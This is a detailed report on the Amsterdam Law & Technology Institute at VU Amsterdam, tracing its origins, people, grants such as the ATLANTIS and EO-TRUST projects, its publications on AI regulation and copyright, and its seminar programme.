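# The Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute (ALTI) at VU Amsterdam: founding, mission, people and output

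## How ALTI began and what the university says it does

The Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute (ALTI) is a small group of legal scholars at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU Amsterdam) who teach and research how the law deals with new technology. Their subjects include online services, smart devices, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The group is part of the law faculty of VU Amsterdam, a separate institution from the University of Amsterdam. ALTI dates from around 2018 and held its official kickoff on 8 November 2021. Two other VU groups came before it, the older dating from 1984.

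### Where ALTI sits in the faculty

Judging by how the faculty groups its staff, ALTI does not seem to be a separate unit on the organisation chart, although it is called an institute.

The law faculty has more than 300 staff and some 4,500 students, according to a VU Amsterdam job advertisement. Scholars hold their posts in departments. The most relevant one for most of this report is the Department of Transnational Legal Studies, whose 25 or so staff cover public international law, EU law, and internet and technology law. Departments are divided into smaller subject sections, such as Internet Law. Research programmes group people by theme, whatever their section, and one person can belong to two. Researchers are usually also affiliated with the Kooijmans Institute, a research institute inside the faculty. For example, a VU Amsterdam portal page lists Albert Bomer, a professor of tax law,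 under Tax Law, the Kooijmans Institute, and two programmes, "Law & Technology" and "Law, Markets and Behavior".

VU Amsterdam's staff page *prof. mr. Arno Lodder* lists five formal affiliations for the professor of internet governance and regulation (the Internet Law section, the Kooijmans Institute, the Network Institute and two research programmes) and mentions ALTI only further down, in the biography. VU Amsterdam's *dr. Thibault Schrepel, LLM*, the page of an associate professor often associated with ALTI, also omits the institute from his formal affiliations and mentions it only in the biography. Silvia De Conca, an assistant professor, says on a VU Amsterdam profile that her post is in the Transnational Legal Studies department and that she is a board member of ALTI.

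The university's research portal, the database where staff register their publications and activities, labels ALTI an "External organisation". This can't be literally correct, since VU's own staff pages place ALTI inside the university. The portal probably has no place for ALTI in its tree of faculties and sections, and so lists it with external organisations.

ALTI has a board, a website, a mailing list and people who call themselves members, but it looks more like a standing collaboration among colleagues than a unit of the faculty. By contrast, Leiden University's *Four decades of eLaw* (2025) describes eLaw, the comparable group there, as a department in its own right.

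### Two predecessors

Most of what is known about ALTI's origins comes from the two-sentence abstract of VU Amsterdam's *New research program Law & Technology, and new co-directors ALTI*, a web item dated 15 September 2023. Its author dates ALTI's start to "approximately 2018" and recalls showing a single introductory slide at the kickoff on 8 November 2021. The slide traced ALTI back through the Center for Law and Internet, established in 2010, to the Computer/Law Institute, established in 1984.

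The author writes as "I" and is most likely Lodder, though the evidence is circumstantial. Lodder's list of doctoral students on a VU Amsterdam profile includes one from 2003, supervised jointly with Henrik Kaspersen, who held VU's chair in computer law. The connection therefore dates back to the years of the first institute. Lodder also registers short web pieces in the portal under the same "popular" heading as the 2023 item. An older copy of the biography, preserved on a course-listing site as Coursalytics' *Arno Lodder*, has "Center for Law and Internet" where the current version has ALTI. Schrepel and De Conca, the other two people who appear most often in ALTI's early papers, fit less well because their visible links with the group begin in 2022 and 2021.

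Other evidence supports the history given on the launch party slide, more firmly for the second predecessor than for the first. The slide alone would be a slightly suspect source, because a new group has an incentive to claim a long history.

The Computer/Law Institute began a year before Leiden's eLaw (1985), which Leiden University counts among the first academic institutes to focus on computer science and law. The VU institute's day-to-day work is harder to trace. The essay *Delphi revisited* (1990) appeared in a volume in memory of Guy Vandenberghe, with Kaspersen and A. Oskamp among the editors. The volume was the eighth in a series called "Computer/law", and the series name suggests a tie to the institute. Kaspersen's chair is better documented. Conference notes published as ICTlogy's *Cybercrime* describe Kaspersen as its former holder. Computer crime was evidently a main interest,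 since *Inleidingsspeech als General-reporter Cybercrime Conference 22-11-2001* (Kaspersen, 2002) is the opening speech Kaspersen gave as general rapporteur of an apparently international conference. The portal gives no other details of the event. The theses that Kaspersen and Lodder supervised together were on other subjects, one on computerised checks in the administration of social assistance (2003) and one on online mediation (2007).

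Vandenberghe may have led the institute, followed by Kaspersen, but this is a guess, because a memorial volume and a chair are evidence of standing in the field and don't establish who ran the institute.

Robohub's author page *Rob van den Hoven van Genderen* introduces its subject, who was also managing partner of an Amsterdam law firm, as director of the Center for Law and Internet. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether van den Hoven van Genderen was director from the Center's start in 2010, or for how long.

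Teaching grew during the Center's years. Lodder's chair dates from 2011 and was the country's first in internet law, according to the author note to Lodder's *Cyber Law in the Netherlands*. A Dutch-language master's in internet law, intellectual property and IT began the same year, followed by an English-language bachelor's minor in technology, law and ethics in 2017 and an English-language master's in international technology law in 2018. VU Amsterdam says Lodder's technology law group now offers about 20 courses, on subjects from e-commerce to robots.

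That last master's began in about the year the 2023 web item gives for ALTI's start. Perhaps the two are connected, and the group wanted a broader name because "internet" no longer covered its work. No source connects them, but the successive names (computer, internet, technology) reflect what lawyers in the field were worrying about at the time.

### Three possible starting dates

The date "approximately 2018" comes from one person's recollection five years later, and no other datable source confirms it. The older copy of Lodder's biography lists a book from 2018 and still gives the Center as the affiliation, so the new name had not yet replaced the old one everywhere by then. This is consistent with either a slow start or a plan that existed mainly on paper until 2021.

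The evidence for 2021 is much better. The kickoff was on 8 November 2021, and the research portal lists the researcher Kirill Ryabtsev as an ALTI member from 2 November. De Conca's curriculum vitae (2026) also dates her seat on the ALTI board from 2021.

Outsiders often say that Schrepel founded ALTI in about 2022, an impression that probably came from the newsletters Schrepel sent that year. The May issue of *ALTI updates* (Schrepel, 2022) was a digest of blog posts, interviews and events, signed "The ALTI Board". The June issue ended with Schrepel's own signature, which included the title "Co-director, Amsterdam Law & Technology Institute". In December, ALTI (2022) told readers about a series of recorded conversations, an upcoming conference in Amsterdam and another event in Miami.

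The account is right that Schrepel was a leading figure by the middle of 2022 and that the year was busy and very public. But its founding date is wrong, because ALTI had already held its kickoff in November 2021. The May digest also reports that a training programme ALTI ran with the University of Indonesia held its closing seminar on 24 March.

The word "founder" has no support either. "Co-director" implies at least one other director, and directing a group is not the same as starting it. Schrepel's staff page is stronger evidence. It lists Schrepel as the founder of the Computational Antitrust project at Stanford (on the use of computational tools in competition law) and the *Network Law Review*, and as a co-creator of the Dynamic Competition Initiative, but it mentions ALTI only as a place where Schrepel works. If Schrepel had founded ALTI, the page would probably mention that too.

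This is not proof. Schrepel may well have been one of several people who turned a loose plan into a working group in 2021, and someone might fairly call that co-founding. Lodder's long presence makes it plausible that Lodder was the founder, but nothing establishes it. It is safe to say that ALTI grew out of earlier VU groups, began around 2018 and launched officially on 8 November 2021, with Schrepel as a co-director by June 2022.

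### What changed in 2023

The title of the September 2023 web item announces two pieces of news together: a new research programme, and new co-directors for ALTI.

VU set up the Law & Technology Research Programme in 2023 to bring together all of its legal scholars with an interest in technology. The programme's page, VU Amsterdam's *Law & Technology*, lists Schrepel as director. The programme is much broader than ALTI. Its page mentions consumer law, space law, criminal law, tax law and labour law alongside the internet law that has always been the core of the VU groups. Because the names are similar, a reader who finds Schrepel described as "director of Law & Technology at VU" could easily take that to mean ALTI.

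The abstract does not name the new co-directors, and it is not clear who they were. De Conca may have been one, because two months later ALTI (2023) listed her as the contact for an event with three visiting researchers from Mexico. But her 2026 curriculum vitae lists a board seat and no directorship, and people usually include their more senior title. Lodder may also have been one, but the evidence for that is no stronger.

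Schrepel was an ALTI co-director in 2022, and now directs the programme and mentions ALTI only as an affiliation. Together, the two announcements suggest that Schrepel probably gave up the co-director post to direct the programme, and that ALTI had to fill the vacancy. This is an inference from titles, and Schrepel could have held both posts for a time.

ALTI remained distinct from the larger programme. In the November 2023 invitation, "The ALTI Board" still addresses "ALTI Members" and promises that the newsletter will resume soon. Two years later, in *20 Nov, 12.00 Decoding Legal AI*, Lodder (2025) used the same mailing list to announce a lecture and two competition law events under ALTI's name.

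### The stated mission

The fullest statement of ALTI's purpose is a paragraph in the research portal. According to this description, its members are united by the question of how new technological developments relate to the law. This is divided into four questions: whether the developments fit within the existing legal framework, whether new laws are needed, what those laws should look like, and whether the law should encourage a technology for its benefits or restrict it because of its risks.

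These questions come in a sensible order, roughly the one a lawyer would follow in a new case. For the "sharing economy" of Uber and Airbnb, the subject of an article in the June 2022 digest, the first step is to ask whether such a company fits an existing legal category. According to the article, the law has no clear definition of the sharing economy. The next steps are to ask whether to write one and what it should contain. The fourth question, whether a technology's benefits outweigh its dangers, requires facts about the technology and a view about what matters, rather than a reading of statutes and cases.

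The paragraph is attached to Ryabtsev's membership entry, which is not a prominent place for a statement of purpose, and it contains a slip (technologies might be restricted "to see their risks") that suggests it wasn't carefully edited. It is still decent evidence of how people at ALTI understood their common purpose, but it doesn't show how they divide their time. A group could spend years on the first question, never work on the fourth, and keep the same description.

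The research programme has six aims, and about half of them overlap with ALTI's questions. Put briefly, they are:

- to study where legal and ethical rules hold technology back and where they spur it on;
- to find out what effect the law has on technology, and to design legal rules with that in mind;
- to identify the needs for law that new technology creates;
- to explore what people's dealings with technology mean for law and society;
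- to weigh the competing rights and interests at stake;
- to promote openness, inclusion and diversity.

The third aim is close to ALTI's question about whether new laws are needed, and the second includes the question of what they should look like. ALTI's questions all concern how the law should respond to technology that already exists, but the programme's second aim also covers how the law affects technology. The fourth aim is even further from library-based legal research, since finding out how people and machines affect each other means observing people. The sixth is more a commitment about conduct than a research question.

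Schrepel had made a related argument the year before the programme began. "Law + Technology", an article summarised in the June 2022 digest, rejects the classical "law & technology" approach and argues that law and technology do more for the common good together than separately. The programme Schrepel now directs has the ampersand in its name, but its stated purpose is partly similar to the article's argument, in that it includes using law to promote the opportunities of new technology while also addressing the challenges.

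The largest difference is that ALTI's description mentions no other disciplines, while the programme's page describes its researchers as collaborating with technology scholars from computer science, sociology, psychology and economics. The page is about the best possible evidence for the programme's existence, launch year and director, because a university creates a research programme largely by declaring it. It is weaker evidence of collaboration, which requires a second party, because it identifies no partner department or joint project and names no computer scientist or economist.

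## Who works at ALTI and how it is paid for

Most people at ALTI are employees of the VU law faculty, and the university pays their salaries. The traceable research grants are for particular projects. The largest is a European Research Council (ERC) grant of €2 million, which Schrepel won in late 2025. University staff pages, vacancies and grant notices give no budget for ALTI itself.

### The core staff

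Lodder, the professor of internet governance and regulation, is the senior member. He works on most areas of internet law, from liability and online contracts to privacy, free speech and cybercrime. According to VU Amsterdam, he has written or edited more than 30 books and supervised twelve completed doctorates, half of them since 2019. He has sat on the scientific and technical council of SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, since 2020 and has been a judge at the Amsterdam district court since 2021.

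Schrepel is an associate professor who works on competition law in digital markets. He approaches it through complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts.

Much of what Schrepel is known for is outside ALTI. VU Amsterdam lists him as a faculty affiliate at Stanford University since August 2020 and an adjunct professor of law at Cornell Tech in New York since January 2026. The Stanford post is at CodeX, a centre for legal informatics, and is a non-residential fellowship, according to Stanford Law School's *Thibault Schrepel*. CodeX also hosts his Computational Antitrust project, which brings together 82 competition agencies and over 50 academics, according to Stanford CodeX's *Computational Antitrust*. Schrepel founded both this project and the *Network Law Review*, but his job at ALTI does not by itself make either one an ALTI activity.

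De Conca, an assistant professor and ALTI board member, studies deceptive design (also called "dark patterns"), features of websites, apps and games that manipulate users' choices. Her other main subject is privacy, especially in homes full of connected devices. She practised law in Rome and Milan before earning a doctorate at Tilburg University in 2021 with a thesis on smart speakers. VU Amsterdam says her work combines traditional legal research with empirical methods.

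The fourth core member is Ioana Bratu, an assistant professor of space law. Her VU Amsterdam page, *Ioana Bratu*, listed her as co-director of ALTI in late November 2026. She is therefore probably one of the co-directors referred to in the 2023 web item *New research program Law & Technology, and new co-directors ALTI*, although her page does not date the appointment. It is unclear who shares the post with her.

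The group grew out of internet law, and its co-director specialises in space law. Her doctoral thesis links the two. In it she examines who is liable when an AI system that relies on satellite navigation causes damage. Lodder co-supervised the thesis, and she defended it in 2024. Before joining VU she worked as an attorney for ten years.

### Lecturers, affiliates and doctoral candidates

According to Copyright Society's *Zachary Cooper*, Cooper is a researcher and lecturer at ALTI who works on how copyright applies to media made with generative AI. He is also one of Lodder's doctoral candidates, with a thesis called "The Artificial Artist". Vardâyani Djwalapersad is a lecturer and researcher at VU. CPDP's *Vardâyani Djwalapersad*, a speaker profile from a data protection conference, lists her as an ALTI member whose topics include algorithmic discrimination and predictive policing.

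Kirill Ryabtsev is closer to an affiliate. The European Law Institute's page on him describes him as a research fellow of ALTI who also has positions at VU and at the law firm Loyens & Loeff, where he specialises in data protection, EU law and competition law. His doctoral thesis is about whether blockchain forks, in which one blockchain splits into two, can harm competition. He also edits for the journal of Schrepel's Stanford project, so he has ties to Schrepel through both VU and Stanford.

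Lodder's list of current doctoral candidates has five names besides Cooper's:

- Magdalena Jozwiak, on privacy and freedom of speech;
- Sam Rezai, on disclosures in American and European e-commerce;
- Marianne van der Werf, on AI and child sexual abuse material;
- Paola Cardozo, on data spaces, which are shared arrangements for exchanging data;
- Eline Leijten, on transparency.

De Conca co-supervises Rezai and Cardozo, who are Lodder's students. The list does not mark them as members of ALTI. Being supervised by an ALTI professor doesn't establish that they are members, though they may well think of themselves as such.

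### Size and teaching load

In April 2026, VU Amsterdam advertised for another assistant professor (*Assistant Professor Law & Technology*) to join ALTI and its "team of over 10 specialists". Sources confirm ties to ALTI for seven people (Lodder, Schrepel, De Conca, Bratu, Cooper, Djwalapersad and Ryabtsev), so the university's figure probably includes some doctoral candidates, or colleagues whose membership is harder to trace.

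The new colleague would coordinate two or three of the group's 20 bachelor's and master's courses, supervise theses, help supervise doctoral candidates and apply for research grants. At that rate, the group needs roughly seven to ten course coordinators, so teaching must occupy most of a team this size.

The post was for at least four days a week and paid €4,728 to €6,433 gross a month for full-time work. The first contract would last 18 months and could lead to a permanent one. Applicants interested in cybersecurity or digital sovereignty (roughly, a country's ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign suppliers) had an advantage, as did Dutch speakers. Lodder was the contact. It is unclear whether VU filled the post.

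The courses belong to ordinary university programmes. Lodder teaches in the bachelor's minor and the two master's programmes that began between 2011 and 2018, including International Technology Law. His courses include e-commerce law and a Dutch-language course on negotiating IT contracts. The group added a bachelor's course on robots and AI in 2017/18, and master's courses on the same subject and on blockchain a year later. Cooper coordinates a course on the law and ethics of AI and robots. Bratu created the master's course on the law and governance of outer space technologies and coordinates a bachelor's course on regulating emerging technologies.

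### ATLANTIS

ATLANTIS is Schrepel's five-year project on computational antitrust. It covers what the law should allow competition agencies to do with AI and other computational tools.

The agencies already use them widely. Schrepel gives examples in *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog. Spain's agency uses a machine learning system called BRAVA to look for rigged bids in public procurement. The Greek agency analyses the metadata of emails seized in raids to find out which companies were in contact. The Chilean agency monitors the prices of more than 80,000 products for anomalies.

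Schrepel argues that the rules for investigations assume an older way of working, in which officials request documents, read them and draw conclusions that a court can retrace. Computational tools strain these rules both when agencies collect data and when they process it.

Collecting data is difficult because the tools need far more of it than a traditional investigation does. Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on competition enforcement, lets the European Commission request information that is necessary for an investigation. Neither its drafters nor those of the 2019 directive that strengthened the national agencies had continuous, large-scale flows of machine-readable data in mind. An agency that wants a representative dataset is therefore limited by data protection, business secrecy and the right not to incriminate oneself. A company that receives a sweeping request cannot easily tell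 what it may refuse.

An AI system used for processing can inherit biases from its training data. If it picks one market for investigation over another, nobody outside the agency can examine the choices behind the selection. An agency must also give reasons for its decisions, which is hard when part of the analysis comes from a model its own staff can't fully explain.

CORDIS's *Sustainability, trust and accuracy throughout computational antitrust*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, describes computational antitrust as "poised to collapse" without legal reform. The blog post is more moderate, supporting the use of the tools but warning that courts may annul decisions once they start to probe how agencies produced the evidence. The moderate view is easier to believe because Schrepel cites no decision that a court has annulled on these grounds, and project summaries written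 for funders tend to make problems sound urgent.

The planned work has three parts. The part on accuracy is about whether the EU rules on data collection need updating, and the part on fairness covers bias, explanations, AI-generated evidence and standards of proof. The third, which Schrepel calls sustainability, is about the institutions that agencies need to keep using these methods.

VU Amsterdam announced on 9 December 2025 that Thibault Schrepel had won an ERC Consolidator Grant (*ERC Consolidator Grant for Thibault Schrepel*, 2025). The grant is worth €2 million and runs from 2026 to 2031, under agreement number 101228709. Consolidator Grants help established researchers strengthen an independent team or programme.

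Most of what is known about the team comes from Schrepel's recruitment notice, *Three fully funded PhD positions in Competition Law and AI*. Two of the posts are for lawyers, one on data collection and one on fairness. The third, for someone with computational training, covers both subjects. Its holder will document the data that agencies collect, audit publicly documented AI systems for bias and build prototype tools that explain their results. A postdoctoral researcher in institutional economics will join about a year later.

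The doctoral posts last four years, with the first year on probation, and pay €3,059 to €3,881 gross a month. Teaching takes up at most 20% of working time. With holiday pay and the year-end bonus, the three salaries total roughly €0.5 million to €0.65 million over the four years, before employer contributions. That leaves most of the €2 million for other costs, such as the postdoctoral researcher, fieldwork, workshops and a closing conference.

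The doctoral candidates are to get interviews and visits at competition agencies through Schrepel's Computational Antitrust network at Stanford, which is not part of ALTI. A new project would have difficulty arranging such access from scratch.

The university calls the arrival of researchers with computational and economic training a first for the law faculty. If ATLANTIS goes to plan, it will be much better evidence of interdisciplinary work than the research programme's general statement that its members collaborate with computer scientists and economists. However, the computational post is also open to lawyers with strong technical credentials, so it may not go to a computer scientist.

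Applications closed on 15 September 2026, with interviews most likely in October and a start date of 1 December. That left little time for anyone who had to move from abroad or work out a notice period. It is unclear whom Schrepel hired or whether they started on time.

### Smaller and shared grants

Bratu leads the other large recent project, EO-TRUST, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded in July 2026. It aims to keep satellite observations of the Earth available and trustworthy in Europe even if foreign digital infrastructure fails. According to VU Amsterdam's *NWO-grant for Ioana Bratu's research on resilient Earth Observation data* (2026), the team includes Lodder and scientists from VU and the University of Twente. The law faculty will build legal and ethical requirements into the technology from the start.

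The announcement gives no amount for EO-TRUST alone. NWO is paying over €5.3 million to four projects, an average of about €1.3 million each. EO-TRUST's share has to be divided between two universities and several disciplines, so the law faculty's portion may be quite small.

EO-TRUST also comes closest to corporate funding in these records. Its partners include the Dutch defence ministry and two companies, Caeli and Black Holes. Companies and other organisations are adding €1.5 million across the four projects, but the announcement does not break this down by partner. The call notice for the funding round, Holland High Tech's *Open* (2025), invited joint proposals from researchers, companies and civil society organisations.

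An older grant came from Nuffic, the Dutch organisation for international education. Bratu secured it in 2020 for a two-year project to strengthen cybersecurity teaching in Indonesia. It very likely funded the training programme with the University of Indonesia that ALTI closed in March 2022, since the country and dates match.

De Conca's projects are harder to trace to a funder. From November 2022 to July 2023, she and a colleague, D. Spagnuelo, studied deceptive design in website privacy notices. They asked whether these notices meet the transparency requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and planned a technical tool to compare sectors such as banking and social networks. VU Amsterdam lists itself as the lead partner and no funder. Another project, which De Conca led with N. Huijts from June 2024 to November 2025, also has no listed funder. Both projects were short enough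 that small internal grants could have paid for them, but this is a guess.

### Whose money is it?

None of these grants is ordinary income for ALTI. The ERC chose Schrepel and his proposal, and the money goes to the university as host, to be spent on that project. Schrepel can't use it to pay for Cooper's teaching or for an ALTI conference on space law. ERC rules also allow a grant holder to move a project to another university. If Schrepel did that, most of the remaining money would go with him.

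According to Schrepel's advertisement, ALTI will host ATLANTIS, gaining at least three junior researchers and a series of workshops. The researchers' contracts, however, place them in the Department of Transnational Legal Studies. ALTI hosts the €2 million project but did not receive the money itself.

Summer Schools in Europe's *Space Law & Artificial Intelligence* lists a €500 fee for a 2023 course under ALTI's name, but it is unclear whether the institute or the university kept the money. The staff pages, vacancies and grant notices contain no donor list and mention no corporate gift to the institute. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because a university would not normally publish such information on a staff page or in a job advertisement.

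The university publishes its staff's outside posts under the heading "ancillary activities". De Conca has none listed, and Bratu has one, an affiliation with a university in Paris. The lists do not show who pays for staff members' research, and they leave out looser ties. For example, *Thibault Schrepel on Computational Antitrust*, from the American think tank ICLE, calls Schrepel an "affiliated scholar" of the think tank, but this does not appear on his VU list. The item dates from when the Stanford project was new, so the affiliation may have ended. The affiliation was Schrepel's, not ALTI's, and the item mentions no payment.

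## What ALTI publishes and organises

ALTI's staff mostly write about how the law deals with new technology, usually by the traditional method of interpreting legal texts. Some also draw on other fields, such as complexity science and research on how people use computers. Since 2024, ALTI's events have mainly been lunchtime seminars with outside speakers, many of them competition lawyers and economists.

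### Can the law keep up?

Two recent works deal with technology law as a whole. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel argues that the EU should abandon "future-proof" laws, whose broad wording is meant to cover technology that doesn't exist yet, and instead write laws that legislators and regulators can revise in an orderly way.

His main example is the EU's AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care or policing, and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A model that can help with a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software has no single purpose, so it did not fit the draft's categories even on a generous reading. Legislators had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which they could do only because the act had not yet passed.

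Schrepel then checks eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 against 14 criteria. These cover who monitors a law's effects, what triggers a review, which parts can change, and whether any institution is responsible for learning from experience. Nearly all the laws require regular reviews, typically every three to five years. But only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires anything close to real-time data from companies, and only the Chips Act and the AI Act have proper indicators for judging how well they work. Only the European Commission can start a revision of any of the eight laws.

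He proposes four remedies:

- separate the technical parts of a law, which can change quickly, from core definitions and rights, which only legislators should change;
- collect data in a form that regulators' computers can process;
- let others demand a review, for example a group of member states with at least 35% of the EU's population;
- set up permanent bodies that record each change and the reasons for it.

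Schrepel argues that companies can still plan around rules that keep changing if they know in advance when reviews will happen and what will trigger them. This works for scheduled reviews but less well for the emergency triggers he also wants, since nobody can predict an emergency.

Schrepel calls the comparison empirical, and he does ask the same questions of every law. But his data are the texts of the laws, so this is closer to doctrinal research laid out as a survey, with a theory taken from complexity science. It doesn't show that laws with more of these features adapt better in practice, and most of the eight are too new for anyone to know. His complaint that the review clauses of two laws don't empower the Commission to propose amendments also seems overstated, since the EU treaties already allow the Commission to propose amendments to any EU law.

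Lodder, de Hingh and van der Linden-Smith (2025) take a historical approach to the same problem in *Technoregulatory coherence in information technology regulation*, dividing six decades of regulation into three periods. Until the 1990s, governments mostly discussed possible laws and passed few. For 2000 to 2015, the chapter follows spam, the online grooming of minors, and blockchain. Since 2015, laws have been abundant.

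"Coherence" in the title means the fit between law and technology, an idea from earlier work by Cooper and Lodder. They observed that people design technologies in direct response to the rules, and that the resulting private systems may be incompatible with the law. For example, if nobody operates a blockchain, a duty placed on "the operator" binds no one. According to the abstract of *What's Law Got to Do with It*, an earlier VU work on the same theme, a denser web of rules is also easier to exploit through design.

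If that is right, it is also a problem for Schrepel's proposal that the law should change faster to keep up with technology. If designers are reacting to the law, revising it faster may just make them change their designs faster.

The chapter's method is doctrinal and historical. For the early decades it concentrates on the Netherlands, on the grounds that Dutch initiatives resembled those elsewhere. The resemblance is plausible, but the history of one country can't establish it. The claim that spam has no direct physical counterpart is also a little strong, since paper junk mail came first. E-mail changed the price, because sending another million messages costs practically nothing.

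### Emotional AI, copyright and deceptive design

Eline Leijten, one of Lodder's doctoral candidates, wrote a 2025 book chapter with him on "emotional AI", software that infers people's feelings from their faces, voices or bodies. VU Amsterdam lists it as *On AI That Knows How We Feel, Without Knowing Who We Are*, a title that describes the legal difficulty. The GDPR protects data about identifiable people, and it gives biometric data extra protection when the purpose is to identify someone. A shop camera that registers a smile and keeps no image arguably neither collects data about an identifiable person nor aims to identify anyone, but the shop could use the smile to decide which advertisement to show. Whether EU law covers such "soft biometric" data is a question of legal doctrine. One of the book's editors is Rob van den Hoven van Genderen, the former director of the Center for Law and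 Internet, so the older VU network is evidently still active.

Cooper (2025), in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, argues that copyright should not depend on whether an artist used generative AI, a test that courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to apply. He draws partly on his own use of these tools in experimental music.

Some AI music tools only set the amount of reverb or balance the bass against the treble. Others suggest chords or generate a drum pattern for a song the musician has already written. Services such as Suno and Udio produce a whole song from a short description. Cooper argues that a musician who has used any of these has "used AI", so requiring disclosure of AI use would reveal almost nothing about who did the creative work. Even pressing a button can take judgement. He compares a songwriter who keeps regenerating a drum track until it fits with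 an artist who records session musicians jamming and waits for something good.

To apply the distinction properly, officials would have to reconstruct how each work was made, possibly in more detail than the artist remembers. Disclosure duties also reward musicians for staying silent, because those who disclose may lose rights. And because countries draw the line in different places, a song could have an owner in one country and be free to copy in another. Cooper would rather lawmakers dealt with what happens to copyright when people can produce huge numbers of works at almost no cost. They would have to reconsider, for example, how similar two works must be before one infringes the other.

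Cooper's best argument is the one about enforcement, but it proves less than he wants. Copyright already depends on facts that are hard to check, such as whether a songwriter copied a melody or came up with it independently. Courts deal with this when a dispute arises, without auditing every song. One of Cooper's own examples suggests that copyright can protect part of a work. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but protected the text and the arrangement. Cooper could fairly answer that a comic is much easier to separate into parts than a finished recording.

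Cooper makes a doctrinal and policy argument that draws on a practitioner's knowledge. He describes the tools in detail but doesn't survey musicians or measure how often they use them.

De Conca's recent work makes the most direct use of another discipline. In *No harm no foul*, Santos, Morozovaite and De Conca (2025) start from human–computer interaction studies on the harms of deceptive design. They say that nobody had yet examined these harms from a legal perspective. They develop a taxonomy that covers individual and collective harms, both material and non-material, and compare it with what EU data protection, consumer and competition law require for a remedy.

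This matters because someone tricked into accepting online tracking usually loses no money. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation, so a claimant has to show damage. Research on how manipulation affects people could help with that, but it won't settle a case alone, because evidence that a design harms users on average does not prove that it harmed a particular claimant. The method combines doctrinal analysis with a synthesis of other researchers' empirical work.

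### How interdisciplinary is the work?

These five works support only a modest version of the claim that VU's technology lawyers work across disciplines. Schrepel borrows a theory from other fields, and Santos and colleagues borrow findings. None of the five appears to use computational methods, build an economic model or report a new experiment, and all the authors seem to be legal scholars. The works show an interest in other fields, but not the collaboration with computer scientists, psychologists and economists that the faculty's research programme describes.

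Five works are too few to give a reliable proportion. De Conca's projects with Spagnuelo and Huijts may be better examples of collaboration, and ATLANTIS is meant to include a researcher with computational training. Doctrinal work is not a failing here, because experiments can't determine questions such as whether the GDPR covers a smile.

Staff and doctoral candidates work on AI in competition enforcement, emotional AI and privacy, copyright, liability for AI that relies on satellites, and AI-generated child abuse material. Lodder also co-wrote a Dutch magazine article in September 2025 about AI in education, including the panic over it. Discussion of AI in the courts comes mainly from guest speakers, although ATLANTIS will cover AI-generated evidence. None of these publications, projects or events is about catastrophic risk from AI or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the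 goals their developers intend. When Schrepel discusses general-purpose models, he focuses on how legislators classified them and says little about how dangerous they might be.

### From disinformation to competition law

On 22 June 2022 ALTI held a free afternoon conference on disinformation, on campus and online. Eskens's *Mini-conference* lists four speakers: the owner of a research agency on extremism, a Mexican journalist doing a doctorate at VU, a doctoral student from Leiden and a law professor from the London School of Economics. They were to discuss whether society can let large platforms weigh free speech against the harm of falsehoods, or whether doing so privatises decisions about human rights.

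A summer course on AI and space law followed on 3–7 July 2023, coordinated by Bratu. ALTI (2023) called it a "new edition", so it had run at least once before.

The seminar series "Law, Technology & Economics" began in September 2024 and has dominated the programme since. It was planned as a monthly one-hour lunchtime talk by a guest. The economist Diane Coyle of Cambridge gave the first, on how to assess welfare in a digital economy, and Paul Seabright of the Toulouse School of Economics was due to speak the next month on religion and the market power of AI. ALTI describes itself as a co-organiser in *Speaker series* (2024) but does not name the other party. Schrepel appears to run the series in practice, as he has signed most of the invitations since spring 2025 and often hosts the talks.

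The choice of guests reflects his field. Schrepel (2025), in *Join us for the first seminar of the academic year*, invited members to hear Geoffrey Manne, the president of ICLE, a think tank that once called Schrepel an affiliated scholar. Manne's thesis was that the EU's Digital Markets Act departs from competition law by protecting rivals and holding back leading platforms. In April 2026, according to ALTI (2026), Jonathan Barnett of the University of Southern California was to criticise several influential theories of how companies harm competition, including one about "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to stop it becoming a rival. Schrepel (2025), in *New ALTI Talk (16 May 2025)*, announced a speaker who thinks that layers of EU regulation are breaking up the digital single market.

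Several guests are sceptical of regulation, but not all are, and inviting them doesn't commit the institute to a position. Marco Almada of the University of Luxembourg, a speaker in 2026, studies "technology-neutral" laws, which set general rules without naming particular technologies. According to ALTI (2026), Almada thinks such laws hand someone else the power to decide how the rules apply, which weakens accountability in EU digital law. Schrepel also criticises broad wording in his article, but his objection is that it fails when technology changes.

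Two other talks in June 2026 show the programme's range. ALTI (2026) told its members that Pēteris Zilgalvis, a judge at the EU's General Court, would explain the conditions under which courts may use AI tools, with a focus on human oversight. ALTI (2026) also invited them to hear Jason Potts of Alfaisal University on how digital technology allows innovation within economic institutions themselves, with examples from Saudi Arabia and Chinese cities.

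Some events have been for students and junior researchers. ALTI (2025) announced the first Competition Law Doctoral Forum, a day-long meeting on 25 April 2025. That November, Lodder advertised a competition for master's theses in competition law and a lecture by Douwe Groenevelt, a former head of legal at the chip-machine maker ASML, on what legal AI can really do. Frederic Jenny was to lecture in December on what he sees as five crises of competition law.

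### Is ALTI becoming more active?

The archive of ALTI's public mailing list numbers messages in order, but these numbers are an imperfect measure of growth because they include repeats. Message 8 went out on 9 May 2023, message 13 on 19 September 2024 and message 32 on 3 June 2026. Messages 22 to 25 are all Lodder's announcement of the Groenevelt lecture. He sent it at 11:17 on 12 November 2025 and three more times before two o'clock, perhaps because he thought it had not gone through.

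| Period | New messages | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to September 2024 | 5 | 3.7 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, all messages | 19 | 11.2 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, without the three repeats | 16 | 9.4 |

The rate roughly tripled on the raw numbers, and rose about two and a half times without the repeats. ALTI had sent at least three newsletters in 2022 but had paused them by November 2023, so the first period in the table was probably a quiet one, which makes the increase look larger.

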